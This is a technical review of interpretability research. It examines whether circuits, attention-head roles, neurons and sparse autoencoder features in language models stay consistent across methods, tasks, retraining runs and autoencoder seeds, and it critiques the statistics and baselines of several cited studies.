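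Mahale took every option from published code. The study crossed six scoring objectives with seven ablation operators, four kinds of corrupted input, four evaluation metrics, three thresholds, two prompt variants and five samples of prompts. A seventh objective crashed on every run. That left 15,840 pre-registered settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement of its dominant band of layers (early, middle or late) and its size class (sparse, moderate or distributed).

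The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges, and the statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", covered 41.1% of the circuits, and "late layers, sparse" covered 28.5%. Mahale considers these two contradictory. At its most lenient, the proposed standard for a filing would require one statement to cover at least 80% of the settings.

The contradiction is weaker than it looks because the two statements mostly describe circuits of very different sizes. Every circuit with 5,000 or 10,000 edges received the same statement, which must be "early layers, distributed" because no other statement is common enough. These 2,692 circuits make up 87% of all those that received it. The sparse circuits must be mainly those with 10 or 20 edges. A mechanism's ten strongest connections may well lie near the output while its wider computation begins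 in the early layers, so both statements could be true of the same mechanism.

The layer label may also mean very little for the largest circuits. A circuit with a third of all edges touches nearly every component. If the program compares the number of components in three equal bands of layers, a circuit with all 156 heads and MLP blocks has 52 in each band, and the label "early" could result from how the program breaks ties.

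When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and dropped size from the statement, the layer band differed in 27% of pairs, versus 38% for random circuits. So the circuits contain some information about layers, but the averages combine very different cases. The next table uses the two-part statement, for which the corresponding averages are 27% and 42%.

| Edges in the circuit | Number of circuits | Statements differ, extracted circuits | Statements differ, random circuits |
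|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 to 200 | 1,449 | 34–58% | 64–73% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 692 | 51–57% | 0% |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 2,692 | 0% | 0% |

About 40% of the same-size pairs come from the bottom row, where the statement cannot change. Without them, the share of extracted-circuit pairs in which the statement changes rises from 27% to about 45%. Above 200 edges, random circuits are steadier than extracted ones, and from 1,000 edges up they agree perfectly. Random circuits that large touch every component, so their agreement is uninformative.

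Making the statement coarser helps less than it seems to from the raw percentages. Across all settings, disagreement falls from 77% with twelve possible statements to 57% with three, when only the layer band is left. But two statements picked at random from $k$ equally common ones would differ with probability $1 - 1/k$, which is 92% for twelve and 67% for three. The observed disagreement is 84% of this chance level with twelve statements and 86% with three.

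### Did the surviving circuits work?

Mahale's rule discarded 52.3% of the settings because no circuit met the threshold, but the share varied widely by metric. It was 0.3% for "comprehensiveness", which measures how much removing the circuit hurts performance, 63% for KL divergence, 68% for logit difference and 78% for "sufficiency", which measures how well the circuit performs alone. As a result, over half of the surviving circuits (3,947) qualified by comprehensiveness and only 877 by sufficiency.

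Passing the comprehensiveness test doesn't make a circuit faithful. Cutting ten essential edges can break a behaviour that those ten edges can't produce alone. The accuracy figures suggest this happened often. Accuracy rises with circuit size from 51% to 95%, and 51% is about chance if the test is a choice between the two names. Nearly 40% of the surviving circuits have only 10 or 20 edges.

This matters for Mahale's disagreement with Makou and colleagues, who found that circuits with different edges did the same job. Mahale checked whether two circuits get the same prompts right, using Cohen's kappa:

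$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of prompts on which both circuits are right or both are wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. The circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but kappa was only 0.015. Mahale infers that the circuits are not interchangeable, so the changing statements can't be describing one mechanism in different words.

But circuits that answer at random will have a kappa near zero whatever the model does. Kappa is also a poor guide when circuits work well. Two circuits that are each right on 95% of prompts, and whose errors are independent, agree on 90.5% of prompts but have a kappa of zero, even though for most purposes we would say they do the same job. Agreement between Mahale's circuits rose to 92% with size, while kappa never exceeded 0.047.

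In models above 70 million parameters, the circuits that Makou and colleagues compared all recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Many of the circuits in Mahale's pool fall far short of that, so the two results are compatible. Mahale shows that defensible settings often yield circuits that don't work. That is a problem for a filing, but it is weak evidence about whether working circuits compute different things. Repeating the comparison on the 877 circuits that passed the sufficiency test, at equal sizes, would be more informative.

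The choice of metric also had the largest effect on the statements. Holding it constant reduced the disagreement from 73% to 59%, while holding any other single choice constant reduced it by at most three percentage points. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from analysts testing different properties, since a necessary circuit and a sufficient one can contain different edges. Still, 59% is far too high for an audit. These results come from one model and one task, and a replication on Pythia-160M is planned.

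### Components that every task needs

Finding the same components throughout a task is useful only if other tasks give different ones. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests for both consistency within tasks and differences between them, using six tasks, including IOI, addition and science exam questions, in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, it selects the top 10% of heads and MLP blocks by attribution score. The task's circuit consists of the components selected for at least half of the prompts.

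With EAP-IG scores, this task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the components selected for a single prompt. With relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the ordinary gradient with a signal designed to conserve attribution from layer to layer, it covered 78.4%. The same components therefore recur across prompts more often than they would by chance. If each prompt selected a random tenth of the components, practically none would appear for half of the prompts, and coverage would be zero. For individual MLP neurons, coverage was only about 4%.

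However, the circuits for different tasks were also much alike. Two tasks' EAP-IG circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56, whereas the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for a single task had an overlap of just 0.23. The choice of scoring method therefore changed the list of components more than the choice of task did. Even 0.23 is well above the overlap of about 0.05 expected between two random selections of a tenth of the components.

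A description can be steady simply because it is coarse, as with the Gemma-2 models. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads and only 26 MLP blocks, so the top tenth is 24 components. In the EAP-IG circuits of the two Gemma-2 models, 93.5% and 98.5% of the components were MLP blocks. When nearly every MLP block outranks nearly every head, the list can hardly vary, whether the prompts are about names or arithmetic. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, an overlap of at least 0.85. The observed overlap between tasks was 0.83 in one model and 0.88 in the other.

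Ablating another task's circuit does about as much damage to a task as ablating its own. The gap was only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with EAP-IG and 5.4 with RelP. It stayed small (1.6 and 6.9 points) when the study replaced activity with its mean instead of zero, so zero ablation doesn't explain the small gap. For neurons, the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points. Some of this contrast could be a floor effect, because if removing either circuit destroys nearly all accuracy, the difference between them can't be large. But because the circuits overlap, we would expect similar damage anyway.

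Addition is an exception. When the study ablated only the components in the addition circuit that were not in another task's circuit, accuracy fell by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Components can therefore identify a mechanism if the task depends on a few that other tasks don't need.

Choosing the parts that recur across prompts can even select the wrong ones. When the study used sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B instead of components, 256 features recurred in at least half of the IOI prompts. Zeroing them left accuracy at 100%. Zeroing the features that scored highest for each individual prompt lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats, which cuts its probability by a factor of over 100,000. The recurring features probably encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name change from prompt to prompt.

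One way to remove generic components is to subtract those that also appear on a control task. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) traces the connections that matter for each prediction. Some heads appeared in nearly every IOI trace but disappeared after the study subtracted traces from contrasting templates. Previous-token heads were important for both types of prompt. They are still part of the IOI mechanism, so subtracting components that other tasks also use can leave out some that help perform this one.

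### When shared heads do mean something

Researchers have long taken shared heads as a sign of a shared algorithm. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared GPT-2 medium's circuits for IOI and the Colored Objects task, in which the model reads a list such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter" and must give the colour of one item. Together, the circuits contain 32 different heads, of which 25 (78%) are in both. The model has 384 heads, so two random circuits of this size would share about two.

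This comparison avoids the problem with Gemma because it leaves out the MLP blocks and keeps only about the top 2% of heads at each stage. Merullo and colleagues also note that the known circuit for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit, so a short list of heads can differ between tasks.

Merullo and colleagues' intervention is better evidence than the 78% figure. GPT-2 medium was right on only 49.6% of Colored Objects prompts. The inhibition heads, which on IOI stop the model from copying the repeated name, were active but spread their signal over all the colours. When the researchers adjusted four heads in the middle layers to act as they do on IOI, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the later heads responded as the IOI account predicted. This supports a shared copying procedure, although the model normally steers it by marking the name to avoid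 on IOI and the item to look for on Colored Objects.

### The same head with different inputs

Even a head that reappears with the same role can depend on different information. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace why a head attends where it does on a single prompt. If $x_d$ is the residual stream at the position the head is updating and $x_s$ the stream at the position it looks at, the attention score is

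$$x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_d^\top u_k)(v_k^\top x_s).$$

The matrix $\Omega$ combines the head's query and key weights, and the sum is its singular value decomposition. Each pair of directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ works as a channel, and whatever an earlier component writes along one of them is a signal. The method removes signals, starting with the most influential, until the head stops attending to the chosen position. The removed signals become the edges of the circuit.

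Franco and colleagues applied this to two orders of names. In ABBA, the order used in the Mary-and-John example, the answer comes first; in BABA, which opens with "When John and Mary", it comes second. GPT-2 small's circuits separated cleanly into two clusters, one for each order. Pythia-160M's circuits formed smaller clusters, grouped by the wording of the sentence.

Head 9.9 acts as a Name Mover in both the ABBA and BABA orders, so a list of heads and their roles would show no difference between them. But the combined signals it receives at the final token in the two orders have a negative cosine similarity. In BABA, several heads mark the answer as the "second item in a parallel pair", and head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the end of the sentence. In ABBA, head 9.9 relies on more general cues about repeated structure. Franco and colleagues conclude that different mechanisms feed the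 same head.

A single mechanism would be a simpler explanation for the negative cosine. Wang and colleagues found that the S-Inhibition Heads, including 8.6, mainly transmit the position of the repeated name, which comes second in ABBA and first in BABA. If one direction encodes this information, with opposite signs for the two positions, a negative cosine would result. A cosine near −1 would favour this explanation, while one only slightly below zero would point to separate signals. The different descriptions of the signals support separate mechanisms, but a language model wrote them, and Franco and colleagues call such descriptions suggestive.

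A similar pattern appeared across languages in mGPT, a multilingual model. IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese used many of the same components. The signals grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, with Spanish and Portuguese mixing the most. The shared components would support the claim that the model handles all four languages in the same place, but not that it processes them identically.

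Some of the steadiness of nodes is therefore real, and it is most convincing for short lists of attention heads whose roles have been tested. In the copying circuits of Makou and colleagues, even the edges were steady: 85% to 100% of the connections between previous-token and induction heads appeared in all five conditions. Lists that include most MLP blocks, or over half of the network, agree mostly because they are large. I would give their raw overlap almost no weight unless it clearly exceeds both the chance level and the overlap with a list that the same method extracts for an unrelated task.

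## Do the same heads and neurons appear when a model is trained again?

A head that appears under every change of data and threshold in one model may still have no counterpart in another. How researchers can look for one depends on how the two models are related. Checkpoints from one training run share the same head numbering, as do a model and its fine-tuned copy. If a model is retrained from new random weights, researchers must match heads by what they do because of permutation symmetry. Models of different sizes or designs may not have the same number of heads, and between them only a role can recur, such as copying a name into the output.

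### Checkpoints and fine-tuned copies

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. They extracted EAP-IG circuits at many checkpoints and scored the heads on tests for particular roles. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a Name Mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Head 5.9 was the main successor head, which promotes the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this behaviour near the end of training, just as head 11.0 gained it. The model continued to perform well throughout.

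To find out whether the IOI algorithm persisted, they measured how much of each step ran through heads with the expected role:

$$\frac{\text{effect of ablating the heads with the role}}{\text{effect of ablating every component that could supply the same input}}$$

The ratio was above 70% for the heads that write the answer and generally above 50% for the earlier steps. It did not jump when heads changed roles in any model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the algorithm persists even when different heads come to carry it out.

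This is good evidence that the roles persist, but weaker evidence that the whole algorithm does. The heads were chosen afresh at each checkpoint, and only from those whose ablation reduced the logit difference, which pushes the ratio up. A ratio just above 50% also leaves nearly half of a step to other components, whose contribution could change unnoticed.

Fine-tuning seems to disturb heads less. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) used an entity-binding task with seven boxes, each holding one object. They found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B, each active at a particular place in the prompt. They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned copies of the model, where they replaced every other head's output with its mean and left all MLP blocks intact.

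| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full accuracy | The 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, small added weight matrices | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size had an accuracy of at most 0.01. Guessing among the seven objects would give 0.14, so these ablated models presumably no longer name an object from the list. A circuit for a different task would have been a stricter control.

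When Prakash and colleagues repeated the extraction on the two arithmetic models, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72. The Jaccard overlap is therefore at most 72/175, or 0.41. Despite this low overlap, fine-tuning does not seem to have rewired the model, because in interchange interventions each group of heads transmitted the same kind of information in all four models. Some groups carried the correct object's position in the list, and another carried the object itself.

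They also copied activity from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B on the same prompt. Replacing the output of the heads that fetch the object was enough to raise Llama-7B to the fine-tuned models' accuracy. This works only if both models write information along the same directions. Two separately trained models don't share a set of axes, so copying activity directly from one to the other would be meaningless.

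Both studies are from 2024, and the fine-tuning study covers one task and one base model. The more recent *Rewired or Gated?* reports high overlaps for instruction-tuned models, which is consistent with these findings.

### Attention heads in 1,210 trained models

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) used 26 configurations to test whether models with the same architecture and training data develop the same heads. The 24 small configurations varied in the number of layers (2, 4 or 8), the number of heads per layer (8 or 16), the optimiser, and whether the model had MLP blocks. They trained each of these 50 times. The other two were versions of GPT-2 small's architecture, which they trained five times each.

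An attention pattern $A$ is a table with one row per token, which lists how much attention that token pays to each token before it and to itself. For head $i$ in copy $m$, stability is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\,\max_j\,\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\cos\big(A_i^m(p),\,A_j^n(p)\big),$$

where $N$ is the number of copies, $P$ is a set of 100 prompts, and $j$ runs over the heads in the same layer of copy $n$. Each head thus gets the score of its best match in each other copy, averaged over the copies.

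In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, the average match score was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The least stable layer of the 8- and 12-layer models was always near the middle. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores slightly, but the best match for most heads was still at the same depth.

Training with AdamW, an optimiser that shrinks the weights a little at every step, produced more stable heads than training with plain Adam in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all models without MLP blocks, with almost no change in how well the models predicted text. In the deeper layers, removing an unstable head tended to worsen the model's text prediction more than removing neighbouring heads did. The residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it.

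### What would two unrelated heads score?

Bali and colleagues report no chance level. For this measure it is far from zero, because attention weights are never negative and the causal mask, which stops tokens from attending to later ones, puts zeros in the same half of every table. The first row is also always identical, since the first token can attend only to itself.

Take a head that always attends to the previous token and one that spreads its attention evenly. On a prompt of $n$ tokens their cosine similarity is

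$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n\Big)},$$

which is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability falls sharply as prompts grow from 5 to 50 tokens, and they attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens. A falling chance level could produce the same curve.

Attention to the first token is a bigger problem. As Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) note in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, heads often put all their attention there, which may in effect switch them off. Suppose two heads each put 60% of their attention on the first token and 40% on some other token, never the same one. Apart from the first few rows, their similarity is

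$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.69.$$

These heads could have unrelated functions and still score about as high as the average head in the fifth layer. Picking the best of eight candidates further raises the score expected by chance.

The closest thing to a baseline in the study is a head's average similarity to the other heads in its own layer, which is also lowest in the middle layers. Part of the dip in similarity across copies may therefore arise because almost any two heads in an early or late layer resemble each other. A better baseline would be each head's *best* match among the other heads of its own model. A head that scored 0.70 across copies would have a recognisable counterpart if its best match within its own model scored 0.40, but not if that match also scored 0.70.

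The same baseline would help interpret the effect of AdamW. Weight decay shrinks query weights, which makes attention flatter. Flat patterns look alike, so weight decay may make heads less distinctive rather than more reproducible. Bali and colleagues did find that layers with larger query weights were less stable in all ten of the 8- and 12-layer configurations, although the correlation ranged from −0.03 to −0.84.

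Idle heads could also explain why unstable heads seem more important. A head that attends mostly to the first token is easy to match in another copy of the model, and removing it does little harm. The correlations are also small and noisy, and one based on eight heads has a standard error of nearly 0.4. If the result holds up, though, circuits would be harder to transfer between copies, because the most important heads in deep layers would be the hardest to find again.

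The comparison with the residual stream uses scores on two different scales. Bali and colleagues scored the stream with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two models represent the same inputs as similar, regardless of how each model's axes are oriented. CKA can also be high by chance. Under its simplest form, two independent sets of $n$ random vectors in $d$ dimensions score about $d/(n+d)$, or 0.84 for 100 vectors in 512 dimensions. Their version uses a different kernel, and real activity varies along fewer directions, so their chance level is not 0.84. The stream is plausibly more consistent across copies, since all copies must predict the same text, but the two scores can't establish this.

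### Neurons with a counterpart in every copy

Gurnee and colleagues did build a baseline into their measure. They recorded the MLP neurons of five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds on 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron $i$ in one copy, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each other copy $m$. They then repeated the search after randomly rotating the activity of each layer, and subtracted:

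$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{\,m}\Big).$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a rotated one. The rotation keeps the layer's information but mixes it across neurons, so the second search has as many candidates as the first.

Gurnee and colleagues count a neuron as universal if $\varrho_i$ exceeds 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) passed. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small but 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model of about the same size, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Many universal neurons have a clear meaning. For example, for 18 of the 26 letters, GPT-2 medium has a neuron that responds to the letter and to tokens that begin with it.

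The other neurons may still have something in common across copies. A neuron with a best match of 0.7 and a rotated match of 0.4 fails the test, even though the second copy contains much of the same information, spread over several neurons. The copies also share coarser patterns. In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, neurons that raise the probability of a related set of tokens become common after the halfway point, and neurons that lower it outnumber them in the last layers.

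Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the measurement in GPT-2 small at a quarter, half and three quarters of training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% to 5.7%, and over 80% of those found at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. That figure was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in the early middle layers. The share of universal neurons depends heavily on the threshold used. At the last checkpoint, it was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with a threshold of 0.6.

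Nandan and colleagues also report that zeroing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions much more than zeroing all the others. If so, the model barely needs about 94% of its MLP neurons, which is hard to believe. They may have zeroed only a sample of the other neurons as a control. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons have unusually large weights, so a fair control would use neurons with weights of similar size.

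### The same role in another head

When a model is retrained, attention heads with the same role can appear at about the same point in training but in different positions. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, measured how much each head attends to the previous token in nine copies each of four Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Strong previous-token attention appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in every size of model. A single curve explained 95% of the variance across all copies and checkpoints. The position of these heads varied much more. Tigges and colleagues observed a role passing from one head to another, but this curve would not show such a change because it follows whichever head is strongest at each checkpoint.

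Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a model with 51 million parameters six times on simple stories mixed with a task of recalling a code word. All six copies learned the task, each with different heads. In one copy, ablating four first-layer heads cut accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while ablating four others from that layer had no effect. Differently numbered heads alone don't show that the six copies solve the task differently.

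### Roles across model families

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, looked for the known IOI roles in three models with about a billion active parameters. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different text. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through 8 of 64 alternative MLP blocks. For each role, Xu selected heads by their attention pattern and replaced their output with its mean. For the Name Movers and S-Inhibition Heads, Xu compared the result with that of doing the same to ten random sets of five heads from the same layers.

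| IOI accuracy, change in points | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the intact model | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Without previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Without induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Without five Name Movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Random heads, same layers | +3 ± 4 | −10 ± 9 | −1 ± 5 |
| Without five S-Inhibition Heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Random heads, same layers | −4 ± 7 | −7 ± 9 | −11 ± 14 |

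A different role matters most in each model, and Xu concludes that the search procedure carries over but the circuit does not. However, measuring accuracy exaggerates the differences. OLMoE scores the right name above the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts, but on about 41% its top-scoring word is neither name. Removing its previous-token heads may raise accuracy by suppressing those other words. Removing its S-Inhibition Heads cuts the logit difference, which compares only the two names, from 3.95 to 0.95, so these heads contribute in all three models.

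Pythia's Name Movers may also do more than the table suggests. Removing them together with the S-Inhibition Heads lowered accuracy by 53 points, although the effects of removing each group alone add up to a loss of only 26 points. With both groups removed, the model also scored the wrong name higher than the right one on average. We would expect this if each group partly compensated for the loss of the other.

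Xu tested three more tasks and reports that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model share a main role with a similar effect. The closest pair was OLMo and OLMoE on recalling which city a person lived in. Previous-token heads mattered most in both models, with losses of 32 and 38 points.

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) compared six models that answered questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" correctly at least 98% of the time. In each model, they copied one head's activity from a "Yes" prompt into a run on a "No" prompt and measured how far the answer moved towards "Yes", on a scale from 0 to 1. They also plotted the residual stream along its two directions of greatest variance to see where "Yes" and "No" prompts separate.

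| Model | Top head | Relative depth | Its score | Next-best score | Separation before the top head's layer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.1 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.28 | no |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.20 | no |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.5 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.17 | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.15 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.13 | no |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.4 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.09 | yes, from layer 13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25.8 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.07 | partly, from layer 18 |

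Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models share a circuit in which one or two heads create the "greater than" signal, while Llama and Gemma build it earlier and across many heads. The scores support this for Gemma, but in Llama the top head scores 2.6 times as high as the second, a larger ratio than in any of the Qwen models.

The case for Llama thus depends on the plots, which can miss a small signal. In Qwen2.5-3B, head 20.12 feeds both important heads in layer 24, so relevant information must exist before that layer. Training a classifier at every layer to tell "Yes" from "No" prompts would be a more sensitive test. Bhardia and colleagues traced the connections between heads only in the Qwen models, so whether Llama has a similar chain is unknown.

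### What evidence does a role claim need?

Two models can have "the same head" only if they share their numbering, but heads in any two models can have the same role. Showing that they do requires separate evidence from each model, and an attention pattern is not enough. On the task about people and cities, Xu selected the five heads in Pythia 1B that attended most to the relevant city. Removing them raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of the five attended mainly to the first token and only secondarily to the city.

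Ablation can also mislead. Backup heads can hide a head's real role by compensating when it is removed, and heads that every task needs can look specific to one. When OLMo had to continue sequences such as the days of the week, removing five chosen first-layer heads lowered its score by 81 points, but removing five random heads from that layer lowered it by 58 on average.

Tigges and colleagues therefore required that a head show the expected behaviour and that ablating it reduce performance. For S-Inhibition Heads, they also tested what the heads send and which heads receive it. Removing the position information had to turn the Name Movers' attention towards the wrong name. Passing all of these tests is much stronger evidence of a head's function than a matching attention pattern.

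Heads in two models can perform the same operation but have opposite effects on the task. Copy suppression heads lower the score of a word the model is about to predict if that word has already appeared in the text. In GPT-2 small, these are the Negative Name Movers, which hurt performance on IOI. In Pythia, Tigges and colleagues found that they help, because both names already have high scores and the heads push down the one that occurs more often, which is the wrong one. Descriptions of a head's role should therefore separate what the head does from how it affects the task.

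Comparisons between model families also need to allow for differences between training runs. Xu studied only one trained copy of each model, as did Bhardia and colleagues, so they can't tell whether Pythia and OLMo differ more than two training runs of Pythia do. Nine trained copies of Pythia-410M already exist, and Pythia models of that size can do IOI. Running Xu's role tests on all nine would show how much the results vary between runs.

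## Do sparse autoencoder features reappear from one run to the next?

Heads and neurons are parts of the model, but features come from a separately trained sparse autoencoder. Retraining the autoencoder with a different random seed can therefore produce a different list of features for the same model.

### Two dictionaries for the same activity

An autoencoder's dictionary is the set of feature directions it learns. Suppose a model represents a coloured shape by adding two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for the colour (red or blue) and one for the shape (circle or square). A dictionary with a feature for each of these four properties reconstructs every coloured shape perfectly, using two features at a time. A dictionary with a feature for each of the four combinations, such as "red circle", also reconstructs them perfectly but uses only one feature at a time. This is a smaller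 version of an example in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), which has three colours and three shapes.

Sparsity decides between the two dictionaries for some types of autoencoder but not others. A TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest feature activities on each input and has no further penalty, so with $k=2$ both dictionaries are optimal. The older ReLU type sets negative activities to zero and penalises the sum of the rest. That sum is 2 for the separate properties and $\sqrt2$ (about 1.41) for the combinations, so the penalty favours the combinations even if the model handles colour and shape separately.

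Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that a unique solution exists under certain conditions. They adapt a theorem by which two dictionaries must be identical, up to the order and scale of their features, if both reconstruct the data exactly with $k$ features per input and different sets of $k$ activities never add up to the same vector. The combined dictionary breaks the last condition, because "red circle" plus "blue square" equals "red square" plus "blue circle". Every dictionary with more than $2k$ features breaks it once $2k$ exceeds the dimension of the activity. The theorem also needs data that include a suitable set of

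$$k\binom{n}{k}^2$$

examples for $n$ features. With 8,192 features and $k=64$, that is more than $10^{300}$. The guarantee is out of reach for real language models, so researchers have to measure consistency by training several autoencoders.

### What two seeds share

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same text in the same order, changing only the initial weights. The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they first used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the highest average similarity:

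$$\frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\big(a_i,\, b_{\pi(i)}\big).$$

They did this once with the encoder vectors, which determine when a feature is active, and once with the decoder vectors, which determine what it adds to the reconstruction. A feature counts as shared if it has the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7.

Only 30% of 131,000 features were shared for an MLP block in Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% of 32,768 features for one in Pythia-160M. Almost none of this overlap is due to chance. When Lim, Dasari and colleagues randomly rotated one of two dictionaries in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), no pair reached the cosine cut-off of 0.7. But two features can meet this cut-off and still differ in meaning. In the example above, the cosine between "red" and "red circle" is 0.71, so the two dictionaries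 could count as fully shared.

Across nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a given dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new run, only about 1% would remain unmatched. Some features must therefore reappear in almost every run, while many others hardly ever do.

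Some unmatched features are still meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature and tested how well the description predicted where the feature was active. Features shared by more seeds scored higher on average, but some unmatched ones also scored well. One feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations scored 0.865, although its cosine similarity with its partner in the other run was only 0.10. A single run can therefore miss features that make sense to a person.

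### Which settings and features are steadier?

Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell with more features and with a larger $k$, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, ReLU autoencoders overlapped more than TopK ones, even at similar sparsity. Song and colleagues found the reverse on Pythia-160M, where TopK autoencoders were among the most consistent, with an average cosine of 0.80 after one-to-one matching. They chose the settings that gave each type its highest consistency, and their ReLU dictionaries contained more features that were rarely active, which match poorly. Which type is more consistent seems to depend on the model and the tuning.

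Whether features reappear across seeds can depend more on the training objective than on the type of autoencoder. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) compared ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 small. Dictionaries trained to reconstruct activity were similar across seeds, but those trained only to preserve the model's output were quite different. This suggests that many sets of features can produce the same predictions by different routes through the later layers. The dictionaries were similar again when training also required activity in the later layers to match the original model's.

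Lim and colleagues measured the effect of $k$ in Pythia-70M, with 8,192 features and three seeds. After a billion tokens, 64% of features had a match in both other runs at $k=64$, 56% at $k=128$ and 3% at $k=256$. Most of the features at $k=256$ were never active, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable. The model's activations have 512 dimensions, so $k=256$ is the largest value at which the uniqueness condition could hold.

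Frequent features tend to be more stable across runs. In Song and colleagues' dictionaries, the average cosine similarity between matched features rose from 0.51 for the rarest to 0.96 for the most frequent. Lim and colleagues found that crowding, a feature's average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary, predicts stability better than frequency does. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the stable one is more crowded 82% of the time and more frequent 61% of the time. They had expected crowded features to be less stable, since a crowded region seems to offer many interchangeable directions. But at $k=64$, a stable feature's activity had a median correlation of 0.90 with that of its match and at most 0.03 with that of the second-best candidate, so the matches were specific.

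### What changes with dictionary size

Leask and colleagues compared ReLU dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for one layer of GPT-2 small. Between dictionaries of equal size, 94% of features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.7. But 657 features (43%) in the 1,536-feature dictionary had no match in the 768-feature one. One of them was active on "make sure", and its nearest neighbour in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Adding unmatched features to the smaller dictionary generally improved its reconstructions, so they carried information it had missed.

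Other features in the larger dictionaries were related to features in the smaller ones, but they did not always match one to one. Some features split into more specific versions, and others merged, as "blue" and "square" do in "blue square". To take merged features apart, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. The parts resembled features from smaller dictionaries, but they explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the larger dictionary's features are not just sums of the smaller dictionaries' features.

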